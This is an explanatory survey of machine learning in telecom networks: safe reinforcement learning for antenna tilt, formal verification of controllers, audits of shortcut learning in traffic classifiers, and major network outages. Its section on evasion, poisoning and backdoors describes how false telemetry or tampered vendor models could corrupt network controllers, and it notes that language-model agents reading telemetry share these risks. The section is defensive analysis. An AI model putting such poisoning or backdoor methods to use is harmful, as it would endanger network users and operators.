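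Learning during live operation is harder for an antenna controller than for a video player. A player gets feedback every few seconds, while the tilt policies in the Ericsson studies might act once an hour or once a day. Traffic and users' movements also affect the result of each tilt, so a small improvement would take a long time to detect.

### Learning from logs

Operators already have years of records of tilt changes made by existing rules. *Off-policy evaluation* uses such records to estimate how a new policy would have performed without trying it:

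estimated reward = (1/*n*) Σ [π(*a*|*x*) / π₀(*a*|*x*)] × *r*

Each of the *n* records contains a situation *x*, the action *a* that the old policy took, and the reward *r* that followed. In situation *x*, the old policy chooses action *a* with probability π₀(*a*|*x*), and the new policy chooses it with probability π(*a*|*x*).

Suppose the old policy tilted down with probability 0.1, and the new one would do so with probability 0.5. Each recorded down-tilt gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, because the new policy would have produced five times as many. If both policies otherwise leave the antenna alone, 1,000 records look like this:

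| Action | Records | Weight of each | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt down | 100 | 5 | 50% |
| No change | 900 | 0.56 | 50% |

The estimate is correct on average, but half of it now depends on 100 records. If a concert overloaded one of those cells just after its antenna moved, that bad result counts five times. A standard formula for the number of equally weighted records that would be as informative gives

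(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² / (100 × 5² + 900 × 0.56²) ≈ 360

If the old policy had tilted down with probability 0.01, the weight would be 50 and the 1,000 records would be worth about 40. If it had never tilted down, the log would contain no information about that action.

Vannella, Jeong and Proutiere applied this to 309,435 records from real 4G networks. They used logs because they considered exploration on a live network too risky and expected simulator-trained policies to fail often in practice. The existing rule usually left the tilt unchanged, so tilt changes were rare and got large weights. They therefore also tried a second method, in which a neural network predicts the loss after each possible action and the policy picks the action with the lowest predicted loss. This method is less sensitive to chance, but it depends on accurate predictions.

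The table shows the average loss on records kept back for testing, so a more negative number is better. The ± figures are standard deviations over five random splits of the data.

| Policy | All test records | Equal numbers of each action |
|---|---|---|
| Existing rule | −0.0001 | −0.079 ± 0.007 |
| Trained with importance weights | −0.025 ± 0.018 | −0.104 ± 0.034 |
| Trained by predicting the loss | −0.103 ± 0.030 | −0.138 ± 0.029 |

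On the balanced records, the importance-weighted policy beat the rule by less than its own standard deviation. The other policy's lead was about twice its standard deviation, which is more convincing.

These scores should be treated with caution because they are estimates from the same kind of weighted log, and nobody ran the new policies on a network. The printed scoring formula also divides by the number of records in which the new policy matches the logged action, instead of by the total number of records. Under that formula, a policy that always chose an action with a logged probability of 0.1 would score ten times its true effect. If the software used the same formula, the scores on all test records exaggerate the gains of policies that move the antenna often.

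The team also didn't know the old rule's probabilities, so it estimated them from the log. If the rule always produces the same output for the same inputs, each true probability is 0 or 1, and the weights have no sound basis.

Finally, the method treats each tilt change as a separate decision and ignores its effect on later ones. Learning a full RL policy from logs avoids this simplification. Alizadeh and colleagues at Ericsson did this for handover offsets in 2025.

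### Constraints and shields

When a single reward combines capacity and coverage, a large enough gain in capacity can make up for a coverage gap. Constrained RL prevents this by maximising the reward subject to a separate limit, such as an average of no more than 1% of users without coverage. But because the limit applies to an average, a policy can still meet it if 24% of users lack coverage for one hour of the day and nobody lacks it for the other 23.

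Vannella, Iakovidis and colleagues use the old policy to limit the new one. Their method, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping, counts how often the log contains each action in each kind of state. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy has to use that action in that kind of state exactly as often as the old policy did. It can choose freely only among actions with enough records.

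Suppose the log for cells with weak coverage contains 900 cases of no change, 80 up-tilts and 20 down-tilts, and the threshold is 50. Down-tilts fall below the threshold, so the new policy has to keep choosing them 2% of the time, as before. It can move the other 98% to the remaining action with the higher estimated value. With a very high threshold, the new policy is a copy of the old one, and with a threshold of zero, it is ordinary RL with no protection.

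In practice no two states are identical, so the software has to count records from similar states. The formula in the paper adds up the distances to past records, which would give the most weight to the least similar ones. Distance is presumably a misprint for some measure of closeness, but anyone copying the method should check, because the protection depends on this count.

The team tested the method in a simulated city with 7 base stations, 21 cells and 2,000 evenly spread users. They report that the learned policy was safe and better than the old one, with several kinds of old policy and in worst-case scenarios. Because the users were evenly spread, the test left out stadium crowds, which are among the situations where a tilt controller could do the most damage. Safety was also measured by the reward. If the reward is higher for lopsided scores, a policy can improve on the old one and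 still open a coverage gap.

A shield is software between the controller and the network that blocks forbidden actions. *Symbolic Reinforcement Learning for Safe RAN Control* (2021), also from Ericsson, builds one from a requirement that an engineer writes in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "coverage never falls into the gap range". The method has four steps:

1. Collect records of states, actions, rewards and next states, and divide each indicator into ranges.
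2. Build a map of which states each action can lead to.
3. Translate the requirement into a small automaton that tracks whether it still holds, and search the map for paths that never break it.
4. Block every action that leaves those paths. If no safe path exists, the engineer has to change or relax the requirement.

Suppose coverage can be good, fair or in the gap range. Tilting the antenna down moves a cell from good to fair, and sometimes from fair into the gap. The shield allows the first move and blocks the second. If cells with fair coverage sometimes fall into the gap whatever the controller does, perhaps because a new building went up, the shield also has to block the move from good to fair. If even good cells sometimes fall into the gap whatever the controller does, the shield can't guarantee that a cell stays out of it, and the engineer has to accept a weaker requirement.

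The shield depends on the accuracy of its map. Four indicators with ten ranges each make 10,000 states, and three possible actions in each state make 30,000 combinations. Many of these will have few records or none, and a dangerous result missing from the records can look impossible. With wider ranges, fewer records are needed to fill the map, but each range then mixes safe states with unsafe ones.

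*A Safe Reinforcement Learning Architecture for Antenna Tilt Optimisation* (2020) combines shielding with several baseline policies. The shield can then compare the controller with tested policies, but engineers first need baselines they trust. Monitors that override controllers across a whole network raise further problems, discussed later.

### Proving properties of small controllers

Testing can reveal a bad decision but can't prove that none exists. Formal verification aims to prove that there are no bad decisions for any input in a given range, including inputs that don't appear in any log.

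The method relies on a structure that many neural networks share. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and applies a function called ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. For any fixed combination of neurons that pass their input and neurons that output zero, the network becomes a set of linear equations that a solver can check exactly. But a network with 48 neurons has up to 2⁴⁸ combinations, or about 280 trillion. Solvers can rule out most of them without checking each one, but in the worst case the number to check still doubles with every added neuron.

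*Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) presents whiRL, a tool built on this basis. The engineer specifies which inputs to consider and which behaviour is forbidden, and a solver searches for an input that leads to that behaviour. Any such input is a counterexample, and if none exists, the controller never shows the forbidden behaviour on the specified inputs. To check a sequence of decisions, whiRL joins one copy of the controller per step and adds rules for how each step's inputs can follow from the previous step's.

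The team at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem tested three controllers, including Pensieve, which has 384 neurons, and Aurora, which has 48 and sets how fast a computer sends data over the internet.

| Controller | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | On an excellent connection, it does not stay at the same rate forever | No violation found within 10 steps |
| Aurora | On an excellent connection, it eventually raises its rate | Violated: it can cut the rate to the minimum and stay there |
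| Aurora | Under heavy packet loss, it lowers its rate | Violated: it can keep the rate unchanged |
| Aurora | Under lasting heavy packet loss, it eventually lowers its rate | No violation found within 8 steps; longer searches ran out of time |
| Pensieve | When chunks arrive quickly, it eventually leaves the lowest quality | Violated for every video length tested, from 12 to 36 seconds |
| Pensieve | When chunks arrive slowly, it eventually stops choosing higher qualities | No violation found within 8 steps |

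The third controller, DeepRM, has 20 neurons and assigns jobs to a group of computers. It violated three of four properties, for example by trying to start jobs when no capacity was left. (The paper contradicts itself about which of the four held.)

Some violations probably come from the reward. When Eliyahu and colleagues checked Aurora and Pensieve during training, the properties that held at the end had appeared very early. Aurora never learned the others, no matter how long it trained. Pensieve's reward penalizes stalls heavily, which may explain why it reliably avoids high video quality on slow connections but can stay at low quality on fast ones.

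The counterexamples apply to modified controllers. The solver could not handle Aurora's original neurons, so the team replaced them with ReLUs and retrained Aurora. They also removed the randomness from Pensieve and DeepRM. Some of the original systems also include manual rules that override bad decisions. The results show that this kind of training can leave basic errors in place, but they do not show that the deployed versions made those errors.

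Size is the main limit on the search. For Aurora's last property, it took seconds for up to 3 steps, minutes for 4 to 6 and hours for 7 or 8, and it had not finished after 24 hours for 9. Finding no violation within 8 steps also doesn't rule out one at the ninth. Solvers at the time could handle at most tens of thousands of neurons, even when checking a single decision.

*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a follow-up on the same three controllers, presents techniques that can prove some properties for sequences of any length. One of them, k-induction, shows that a property holds for the first *k* steps, and that whenever it has held for *k* steps in a row, it also holds at the next one. This proves the property for every later step without adding a copy of the controller for each.

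Engineers also have to think of the right properties to check. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, argue that earlier checks covered too little because an expert had to pick each situation by hand. (Some of the Aurora checks did cover ranges, though mostly narrow ones.) Their tool compares two copies of the same controller on slightly different inputs, anywhere in its operating range:

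|π(*x* + *s*) − π(*x*)| ≤ *d* for every state *x* and every small change *s*

This property requires that a small measurement error *s* never change the action by more than *d*. A second kind of property restricts the direction of the change. For a tilt controller, an engineer could require that worse coverage at the cell edge never leads to a stronger down-tilt. Engineers can write such rules without knowing the best action in any state. Zangooei and colleagues tested controllers for video, internet sending rates and the allocation of radio resources. They found errors that checks at single points would easily miss, but the solvers still had limits.

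Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, verify the controller during training. Their software measures how far the controller is from satisfying each property, adjusts the reward accordingly, and continues training until the solver can prove that the controller satisfies them all. They tested this on six standard control tasks, none of which involved a telecom network.

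The tilt policy from the Ericsson simulator study should be a good candidate for verification, since it takes four numbers and picks one of three actions. A solver could show that the policy never tilts the antenna down when the coverage score is below 0.3, but not that no user will lose coverage, because that also depends on buildings, phones and neighbouring cells, which are not part of the neural network.

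### Exploration on paying customers

Recent studies use more real data but still tend not to let controllers explore freely on a live network. Illian, Khalili and colleagues (2026), in *Cells on Autopilot*, trained an RL controller called CellPilot to adjust cell reselection settings, which determine which cell a phone connects to. Operators usually set these by hand and rarely change them. In a study with real-world data, CellPilot outperformed conventional rules for changing the settings by up to 167%, and it also worked in network scenarios other than the one it was trained on.

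That figure is the best case. Recorded data also can't show how phones would have behaved under settings that nobody used, so a model has to estimate it. Pensieve, too, had beaten simple rules before it was tested with real viewers. CellPilot's result is a good reason to run a randomised trial, but it is too early to treat it as a forecast of what an operator would gain.

How much exploration is acceptable depends on how much harm a bad choice can do and how long the harm lasts. Puffer's viewers had chosen to use a free research site, and the worst outcome for them was a frozen picture. *From Simulation to Reality* (2026) concerns link adaptation, where the base station decides how much data to pack into each transmission. If it packs in too much, the phone usually gets the data in a repeat transmission a few milliseconds later, so occasional experiments do little harm. A bad antenna tilt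 can leave people at the edge of a cell without service until the next adjustment, even if they need to call an ambulance.

In 2020, RL had hardly been used to control antenna tilt in live networks. Vannella, Iakovidis and colleagues wrote that the risk of worse service had kept it out of them altogether. The policies in the two Ericsson studies with published test set-ups did not change any live antennas.

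An operator could still allow a small, controlled amount of randomness. For example, the existing rule could make its usual choice 90% of the time and each of the other two moves 5% of the time, as long as engineers had approved all three for that cell. The log would then contain exact probabilities, and no record could get a weight above 1/0.05 = 20. But one decision in ten would differ from the rule's usual choice, by one small step of tilt.

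## Audits that found shortcuts and manipulable inputs

Around 2020, papers on traffic classification and intrusion detection often reported scores close to 100%. One neural network distinguished VPN traffic, which travels inside an encrypted tunnel, from other traffic with at least 99.9% precision and recall. Several models scored above 99% on a public dataset with 13 kinds of attack. The 2018 overview *Deep Learning for Encrypted Traffic Classification* had given a reason to expect such results, which was that deep learning picks its own features from the traffic and doesn't need an expert to choose them. Many people took the scores as evidence that the models were nearly ready for real networks.

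Operators hesitated to install machine-learning models for network security because nobody could explain how the models reached their decisions. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) showed in *AI/ML for Network Security* that this caution was justified, because some of the models had learned shortcuts. These are rules that work on the test data only because of an accident in how researchers recorded it. The test data usually came from the same recordings as the training data and contained the same accidents, so the test could not reveal the problem.

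### Turning a black box into a decision tree

Their tool, Trustee, builds a decision tree that imitates a given model. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, which an engineer can read. The tool needs only the model's answers, so it works on any type of model:

1. Ask the model to label its own training data. Its answers, right or wrong, are what the tree has to reproduce.
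2. Draw a random sample, typically 30% of the data, and train a tree on part of it.
3. Test the tree on the rest of the sample. Add the cases where it disagrees with the model to the data, with the model's answers, so that later trees see them more often.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 50 times and keep the tree that best matches the model. Then cut it down to the branches that handle the most cases, typically ten.
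5. Run the whole procedure about ten times and keep the tree that agrees most often with the others.

Fidelity is how closely the tree matches the model. For a classifier, it is the F1 score of the tree's labels, computed as if the model's labels were correct. Suppose the model labels 40 of 100 flows as attacks, and the tree labels 38 of those 40 and 2 others as attacks. Precision and recall are both 38/40, so fidelity is 0.95. The calculation ignores the true labels because a faithful tree should copy the model's mistakes too.

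Jacobs and colleagues examined seven published models and found a bias, or signs of one, in all of them. These are the three they describe in most detail:

| Model | F1 in the usual test | What the tree relied on | F1 on altered or new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPN detector | 0.955 | Three bytes near the start of the recording | 0.398 with the first 128 bytes altered |
| Detector for several attacks, on Heartbleed | 1.000 | The size of the server's largest reply | 0 on 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks |
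| nPrintML, an intrusion detector | 0.999 | Bits of one header field | 0.282 on traffic from a university campus |

The VPN detector had learned a difference in file format that was unrelated to VPN use. The ordinary recordings all included Ethernet headers, which carry hardware addresses, while about 90% of the VPN recordings did not. The missing header shifted all the data after it, so byte 49 held a protocol number in most VPN samples and part of a hardware address in the other samples.

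A decision tree that checked only three bytes reproduced every decision the VPN detector made on the test data. But altering those bytes didn't change the detector's score, because it could use other shortcuts. So even a tree that matches all of a model's decisions doesn't necessarily show how the model works. Engineers still have to test the explanation it suggests by changing the data.

### A hop counter that identified the attackers

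The nPrintML model received every bit of the packet headers as a separate input, 4,480 in total, and its tree took a shortcut by relying on the "time to live" (TTL) field. The sender sets the TTL to a number, and each router on the way lowers it by one so that lost packets don't circulate forever.

In the public dataset, harmless traffic came from machines inside the recorded network and attacks came from outside it. Most attacks came from a machine running Kali Linux, which starts the TTL at 64, and the flooding attacks came from Windows, which starts it at 128. Suppose the outside traffic crossed two routers before the recorder and the inside traffic crossed none:

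| Sender | TTL at the recorder | In binary | "64" bit | "32" bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside, Linux | 64 | 01000000 | 1 | 0 |
| Inside, Windows | 128 | 10000000 | 0 | 0 |
| Outside, Kali Linux | 62 | 00111110 | 0 | 1 |
| Outside, Windows | 126 | 01111110 | 1 | 1 |

The "32" bit separates every attack from every harmless flow, and the "64" bit then identifies the flooding attacks. A model that reads these two bits gets a near-perfect score without learning anything about attacks. On another network, harmless traffic also arrives from outside through routers, and this rule fails.

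To test the model elsewhere, Jacobs and colleagues recorded about 12 hours of traffic at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and labelled it with the alerts of a conventional intrusion detector. The model missed all 1,344 flows of denial-of-service attempts and detected 14% of the port scans, in which an attacker looks for open services. It labelled most of the traffic harmless, so TTL can't be the whole explanation. Judging by the tree, the model used another shortcut for port scans. Most scans in the training data had one packet, so the model used the absence of a second packet to identify them, but most scanners on the campus network sent two.

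Removing the TTL bits did not stop the model from relying on shortcuts. The team went on to remove other prominent inputs, retraining the model each time, until only the optional part of the TCP header was left. The model still scored 0.990 on the public dataset. It had thousands of inputs, and only a few machines generated the traffic, so many inputs differed by chance between attacks and harmless traffic.

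Collecting new data is a better remedy. *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) describes a platform for doing this and uses Trustee to decide what to collect. Trustee's first trees revealed a TTL shortcut, so the researchers changed the collection to remove it. The next trees relied on the initial window size, a setting of the machines' TCP software, so the researchers changed the collection again. The researchers don't guarantee that the final models are free of other biases. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) searches raw traffic for suspicious fields before anyone trains a model, so its findings don't depend on one model or explanation tool.

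An audit can prove that a model is untrustworthy by finding one shortcut, but it can't prove that a model is trustworthy. An expert also has to recognise the shortcut, because a decision tree that splits on TTL looks reasonable to anyone who doesn't know how the dataset was made. The seven models are not a fair sample of the field, because Jacobs and colleagues could examine only those with public code and data.

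### Packets from one connection in both training and test data

Pretrained models first learn from large amounts of unlabelled traffic, usually by filling in hidden bytes, and then need labelled examples only for the final task. This approach seemed promising and had already worked for language models. ET-BERT, one of the best-known pretrained traffic models, takes its name and design from the language model BERT. Papers reported accuracies of up to 98% on encrypted traffic.

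Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025), in *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, traced much of this success to how researchers split their data. The team, from the Politecnico di Torino with funding from Huawei's French subsidiary, compared per-packet and per-flow splits. A per-packet split assigns each packet to the training or test set at random, so packets from most connections end up in both sets. A per-flow split keeps all packets of a connection in the same set.

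The per-packet split lets a model label a packet by recognising its connection. Each TCP connection numbers its bytes from a random starting point between 0 and about 4.3 billion. Suppose a visit to website 17 starts at 3,100,000,000, and its packets count up from there by about 1,400 each. If most of them are in the training set with the label "17", the model can easily label a test packet numbered 3,100,002,800, because hardly any other connection has numbers nearby. This works without the packet's contents, but it doesn't work for a new visit to the same site, because the numbering starts from a new random point.

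The table shows accuracy at identifying which of 120 websites a single packet belongs to. "Frozen" means that the pretrained part stayed fixed and only a small classifier on top of it was trained on labels, which tests what the model learned from pretraining alone.

| Model | Per-packet split | Per-flow split | Per-flow split, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT | 97.4% | 28.0% | 10.9% |
| YaTC | 98.2% | 36.6% | 15.5% |
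| NetMamba | 97.4% | 40.7% | 8.8% |
| TrafficFormer | 86.0% | 43.7% | 29.7% |
| netFound | 71.0% | 39.9% | 1.9% |
| Pcap-Encoder, by Zhao and colleagues | 88.6% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

The leak explains only part of the drop. For the per-flow tests, the team also cut every website's training data to match the website with the least, and ET-BERT did better in a related test without this cut. A cleaner experiment kept the per-packet split but randomised the sequence numbers and timestamps in both training and test data. ET-BERT's accuracy fell from 97.4% to 52.2%, so these fields accounted for at least 45 points.

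ET-BERT also scored 97.1% when it started from random values instead of its pretrained ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that its pretraining is mostly useless. The results with the pretrained values frozen are stronger evidence for this, because the random-start comparison used the leaky split, where any model could use the shortcut.

Simple methods did better than all the pretrained models. LightGBM, a decision-tree method, reached an F1 of 82.4% on packet headers with the per-flow split. Without IP addresses, its F1 fell to 40.6%, and Pcap-Encoder's fell from 63.7% to 13.0%. An address can legitimately help identify a website, but only until the site moves to another server. The corrected scores may therefore still overstate how well a model would work over time.

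Models that could use several packets of a connection did much better. Even with the per-flow split, netFound identified the website with 90.8% accuracy when the whole model was trained on the labels, but only 28.0% when its pretrained part was frozen. This gap shows that good results after training on labels don't imply that a model's pretrained representations are sound. *NetVAD* (2026) later chose netFound's encoder for detecting intrusions without labelled attacks, partly because it took such results to suggest that the encoder's representations were sound.

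### Further audits and the builders' replies

Beltiukov, Guthula and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Network Foundation Models*, examined how four pretrained models represent flows instead of testing the models on a task. Each model turns a flow into a long list of numbers, and a good model should give different flows different lists. The average similarity between the lists for random flows was 0.86, where 1 means that two lists point in the same direction. NetMamba reached 0.99 on recordings from two real networks. Mathematically spreading out NetMamba's lists raised the F1 of a simple classifier by 0.35 on one dataset, but by only 0.03 on another.

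When the researchers replaced the packets' contents, the lists of three models changed greatly, so these models depend on data that is normally encrypted. netFound's list barely changed in the paper's table, although Beltiukov and colleagues write that all the models have this weakness. On real traffic, the models' lists also had less in common with the measurements that network experts use than they did on most of the laboratory recordings.

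Splitting a dataset by flow can also leak information from the training data into the test data. In *Shortcut in Generalization*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026) put all flows opened by the same machine on the same side of the split. On the public VPN dataset, YaTC's F1 fell from 78.3% to 23.2% and NetMamba's from 72.6% to 23.6%. On a malware dataset, both fell from about 99% to 75%. An operator that will classify new customers' traffic needs this stricter test, while a company watching a fixed set of machines may not.

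Yu and colleagues also corrected a common mistake in audits, which is to blank out the IP addresses only in the test data. The score may then drop because the test inputs look unlike the training data, even if the model doesn't need the addresses. On the malware dataset, YaTC dropped from 99.4% to 88.4% in such a test. When they blanked out the addresses in the training data too, it scored 99.5%, which shows that it could classify this dataset accurately without them.

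Builders of these models have accepted much of the criticism and changed their designs. *ProtoTab* (2026) trains a model on protocol fields instead of undifferentiated bytes. On the 120 websites, it reached an F1 of 51.3% with both models' pretrained weights frozen, compared with 22.9% for netFound. When both models were fully fine-tuned on labeled data, netFound remained ahead, at 89.7% against 83.8%.

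The most detailed reply is *Understanding Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Encrypted Traffic* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026), from a team at the University of Hong Kong and a Huawei laboratory. The team used a per-flow split, hid addresses and ports, and first tested what a model could still learn. Encrypted connections begin with a partly readable handshake. Scrambling the contents of the first recorded packet, which holds the server's side of the handshake, cut accuracy from 90.4% to 61.1%. Scrambling the next four packets cut it only to 89.0%.

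Their model, AlignTraffic, combines two networks that read this visible part byte by byte. It beat simple methods on all four main public tasks, by 6 to 31 points of F1. It also did better than an existing industrial classifier, including in two cities that contributed no training data:

| Test | Industrial classifier, F1 | AlignTraffic, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 165 applications, private dataset | 42.4% | 51.3% |
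| Beijing | 95.4% | 96.1% |
| Xi'an | 84.0% | 88.7% |

These results make a good case that pretraining can help when the evaluation is careful. The transfer to other cities is especially useful evidence because most shortcuts would fail there. But on the 165 applications, the model's accuracy was 94.5% while its F1, which counts every application equally, was 51.3%, so it must do badly on many of the rarer ones. On single packets from the 120 websites, simple methods scored 64% and the model scored 25%. The model also has 396 million weights, around 300 times as many as the classifier for 200 applications that Huawei researchers tested in 2021. That size is a problem for equipment with only an ordinary processor.

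### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors

A shortcut also gives an attacker an opening. The sender of a packet chooses its starting TTL, so a detector that relies on TTL relies on a number the attacker controls. Huawei's *AI Security White Paper* (2018) describes three ways to make a model give wrong answers:

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Where a telecom network is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | The inputs of a finished model | Traffic and measurement reports from devices the operator doesn't control |
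| Poisoning | The data a model learns from | Telemetry used for automatic retraining |
| Backdoor | The model itself, so that it behaves normally until a chosen input appears | Models and control applications bought from other companies |

The last column applies the definitions to networks, but Huawei's own examples come mostly from other fields. In one evasion attack, researchers altered a "No Entry" sign so that an image classifier read it as a speed limit. In a poisoning experiment, adding 8% malicious data to a medical model's training set changed the recommended dose by 75% for half of the patients. The paper's main network example is an intrusion detector that retrains on traffic it collects, so an attacker can influence what it learns.

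Radio controllers are vulnerable to false telemetry. In the load-balancing loop at the railway station, a compromised cell B could report that it was empty when it was crowded, and cell A would then push users into it. One phone sending false reports could do much less damage, because the loop combines reports from many phones. Limits on the handover offset would also cap the damage, whatever the model's output. These effects are inferred from how the loop works, and those measured on a live network could be larger or smaller.

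Poisoning would be harder to notice. A model that retrains continually can already learn to treat a damaged antenna's low traffic as normal, and an attacker could cause the same error deliberately by sending false telemetry. A backdoor is even harder to find, because a neural network has no source code to inspect and the model passes ordinary tests. Language-model agents that read telemetry are exposed to the same risks.

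### Defences and what they cost

Adversarial training adds manipulated inputs, with their correct labels, to the training data. The model becomes more resistant to the kinds of manipulation in that data, but not necessarily to others. Huawei warns that the repeated retraining is expensive, and an operator that updates its models often would have to repeat it with each update.

Input validation checks data before the model uses it. The software can reject impossible values, or compare cell B's reported load with the number of users neighbouring cells have handed over to it. Every check rejects some genuine data. At the error rate in the earlier false-alarm example, a filter would discard 9,600 genuine reports a day. Many of them would probably come from unusual events such as festivals, when the controller needs the data most.

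Data provenance means keeping a record of where each training example came from and who could have changed it. If a base station turns out to be compromised, engineers can remove its data and retrain. Provenance requires storage and record-keeping. It also means leaving out data of unknown origin, which loses examples when labelled faults are already scarce. It doesn't help when a trusted device reports false values, so Huawei also recommends filtering the training data.

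Redundancy means running several models and comparing their outputs. This multiplies the computation required, and it helps only if the models fail in different ways. An input designed to fool one model often fools another trained on the same data. The models therefore need separate training sets, which leaves each with less data.

Huawei combines such measures in three layers. The first contains defences against known attacks. The second makes the model itself easier to test, verify and explain. The third assumes that the model will sometimes be wrong anyway, and builds the surrounding system accordingly:

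- **Isolation:** the model only makes suggestions, and a separate module decides whether to carry them out.
- **Detection:** software monitors for attacks, and when the risk is high it rejects the model's suggestions and hands control to a person.
- **Failsafe:** if the model is not certain enough, the system falls back to fixed rules or manual work.
- **Redundancy:** several models check each other, and the system checks that related data still fits together.

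The third layer is the most useful for a network because it doesn't require engineers to predict the attack. But low certainty is an unreliable trigger for the fallback, as the softmax example showed. A person is also too slow to take over a fast loop, so fixed rules are the only practical fallback there. The white paper proposes this design but doesn't test it as a whole, so it gives no estimate of how many attacks would get through.

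### How capable an attacker has to be

Many evasion attacks in the research literature assume that the attacker knows the model's internal values, which an outsider rarely would. Huawei describes how an attacker can instead send the model many queries and train a substitute on the answers. This method suits a public cloud service, which answers every query, but a controller inside a base station returns nothing, so an outsider could only watch what the network does next.

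Shared data makes attacks easier. All nine pretrained models that Zhao and colleagues list used the same public VPN dataset for classification tests, and anyone can download it to train a substitute model. A commercial model trained on an operator's private data would be harder to imitate. Attackers also have less freedom with network traffic than with images, where they can change any pixel, because an altered packet must still reach its destination and function correctly there.

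Whether poisoning is realistic depends on how the operator trains its models. If one model is trained on telemetry from a network of 100,000 cells, an attacker would need to control 8,000 cells to supply 8% of the data. That is implausible for an outsider but possible for someone who tampers with a vendor's software update. If each cell has its own model, an attacker could reach 8% by falsifying that cell's reports for two hours a day. The medical experiment doesn't show that this share would do similar damage in a network.

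An attacker may not need any of these techniques. Jacobs and colleagues generated 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks with the same tool that produced those in the public dataset. The only change was that each connection closed after the server's reply, as is normal, and the detector missed all of them. The port scanners on the campus network sent their second packet to avoid triggering an older defence against flooding, not to fool a learned model, but most of them still escaped detection.

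## Outages in highly automated networks

The model failures described in the previous sections mostly happened in tests. Large outages on live networks often start with something simpler, such as a routine configuration change. One argument for automation is that people cause most of these outages and software would make fewer mistakes. Official investigations of outages at two telecom operators support the claim about human error, but three outages at internet and cloud companies, which rely heavily on automation, cast doubt on the claim that software would do better.

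### Human error at two telecom operators

The Canadian operator Rogers lost its entire network on 8 July 2022 after staff deleted one filter from its distribution routers, according to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review for the country's telecom regulator. Staff were tidying up the routers' configuration during the sixth of seven phases of an upgrade. The filter had restricted which routes the distribution routers passed on to the core. Without it, the core routers received more routing data than they could hold in memory, and the core stopped carrying traffic within 15 minutes. A limit on how much routing data each core router accepts could have prevented this, but Rogers had not set one.

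Rogers' mobile, home and business services shared the same core, so they all failed together. The outage affected more than 12 million customers and lasted about 26 hours. Many customers could not call emergency services. The base stations were still transmitting, so many phones stayed attached to Rogers instead of looking for another network that could have carried the call. The public version of the review redacts the number of emergency calls that failed.

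Rogers took about 14 hours to find the cause. Engineers normally reached the routers through the network that had failed. Most of their phones were on it too, so the company had to send out other operators' SIM cards. Staff had also made several changes that night and at first suspected the wrong part of the network.

At 2:42 a.m. on 22 February 2024, an AT&T employee added equipment with a configuration error to the company's US mobile network, and other equipment passed the error on. The outage began three minutes later, when the network automatically entered "protect mode" and disconnected every device to stop the fault from spreading further. AT&T's rules required a colleague to check the configuration first, but the *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024), from the US telecom regulator, the FCC, found that nobody had. A second employee had loaded the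 change without this approval.

The outage affected more than 125 million devices and blocked over 92 million voice calls. More than 25,000 emergency calls failed. Engineers reversed the change in about two hours, but full recovery took at least 12 hours because the phones all tried to register again at once and overloaded the registration systems. Rogers had avoided this problem by letting phones back on gradually, which it had learned to do from its April 2021 outage.

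People made both of these errors, but software contributed to the outages. Rogers initially rated its upgrade as high risk, but an algorithm lowered the rating because earlier phases had succeeded. The sixth phase was rated low risk, so it needed neither laboratory tests nor senior approval. Five successes are weak evidence that a sixth phase is safe, especially if it changes something the first five did not. Even if each phase had an independent 10% chance of causing an outage, all five would succeed 59% of the time (0.9⁵). At higher autonomy levels, operators depend more on software to judge when a person needs to review a change.

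The missing review at AT&T is a better argument for automation, because software can block any change that lacks approval. AT&T has since adopted procedures that prevent maintenance from starting until someone confirms the review. In a November 2024 notice, the FCC told operators that missing reviews had also contributed to other recent outages, and that the practices that could have helped AT&T had been available for almost a decade or more.

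### A faulty audit tool at Facebook

On 4 October 2021, during routine maintenance at Facebook (now Meta), a command meant to measure spare capacity disconnected the company's entire backbone, the network between its data centres. A tool that checked commands before they ran should have stopped it, but Facebook (2021) reported that a bug in the tool let the command through.

A second automatic mechanism made the outage worse. Facebook's DNS servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses, automatically withdraw the routes that lead to them when they cannot reach the data centres. This helps if one server loses its connection, because users can then reach another. In this outage, all the servers lost their connections at once and withdrew their routes, so the rest of the internet could no longer find Facebook, although the DNS servers themselves still worked.

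The outage lasted about six hours. It also disrupted the company's internal tools, as the Meta engineer Richard (2022) explained in *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*. Engineers had to get past physical and digital security to reach the equipment. Facebook has not disclosed the exact command or the bug. When Communications of the ACM asked about the audit tool, the company referred to its earlier blog post. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the bug was a rare slip or a sign of a poorly tested tool.

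### Two copies of one program at Amazon

The outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, on 19 and 20 October 2025 began without any change by staff, as far as AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) shows. DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. One program, the Planner, regularly writes a plan listing which machines should receive DynamoDB's traffic. AWS runs three independent copies of another program, the Enactor, so that the service survives if one fails. The copies put the plans into effect by updating DNS records.

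With made-up plan numbers, the failure went like this:

1. Enactor A checks that plan 100 is newer than the plan in force and starts to apply it, but runs into unusual delays.
2. The Planner writes many newer plans. Enactor B applies plan 110 everywhere and starts deleting plans that are much older.
3. Enactor A, still relying on its first check, overwrites plan 110 with plan 100 at DynamoDB's main address in the region.
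4. Enactor B's clean-up deletes plan 100 because it is so old. The address now leads nowhere, and the missing plan prevents every Enactor from making further updates.

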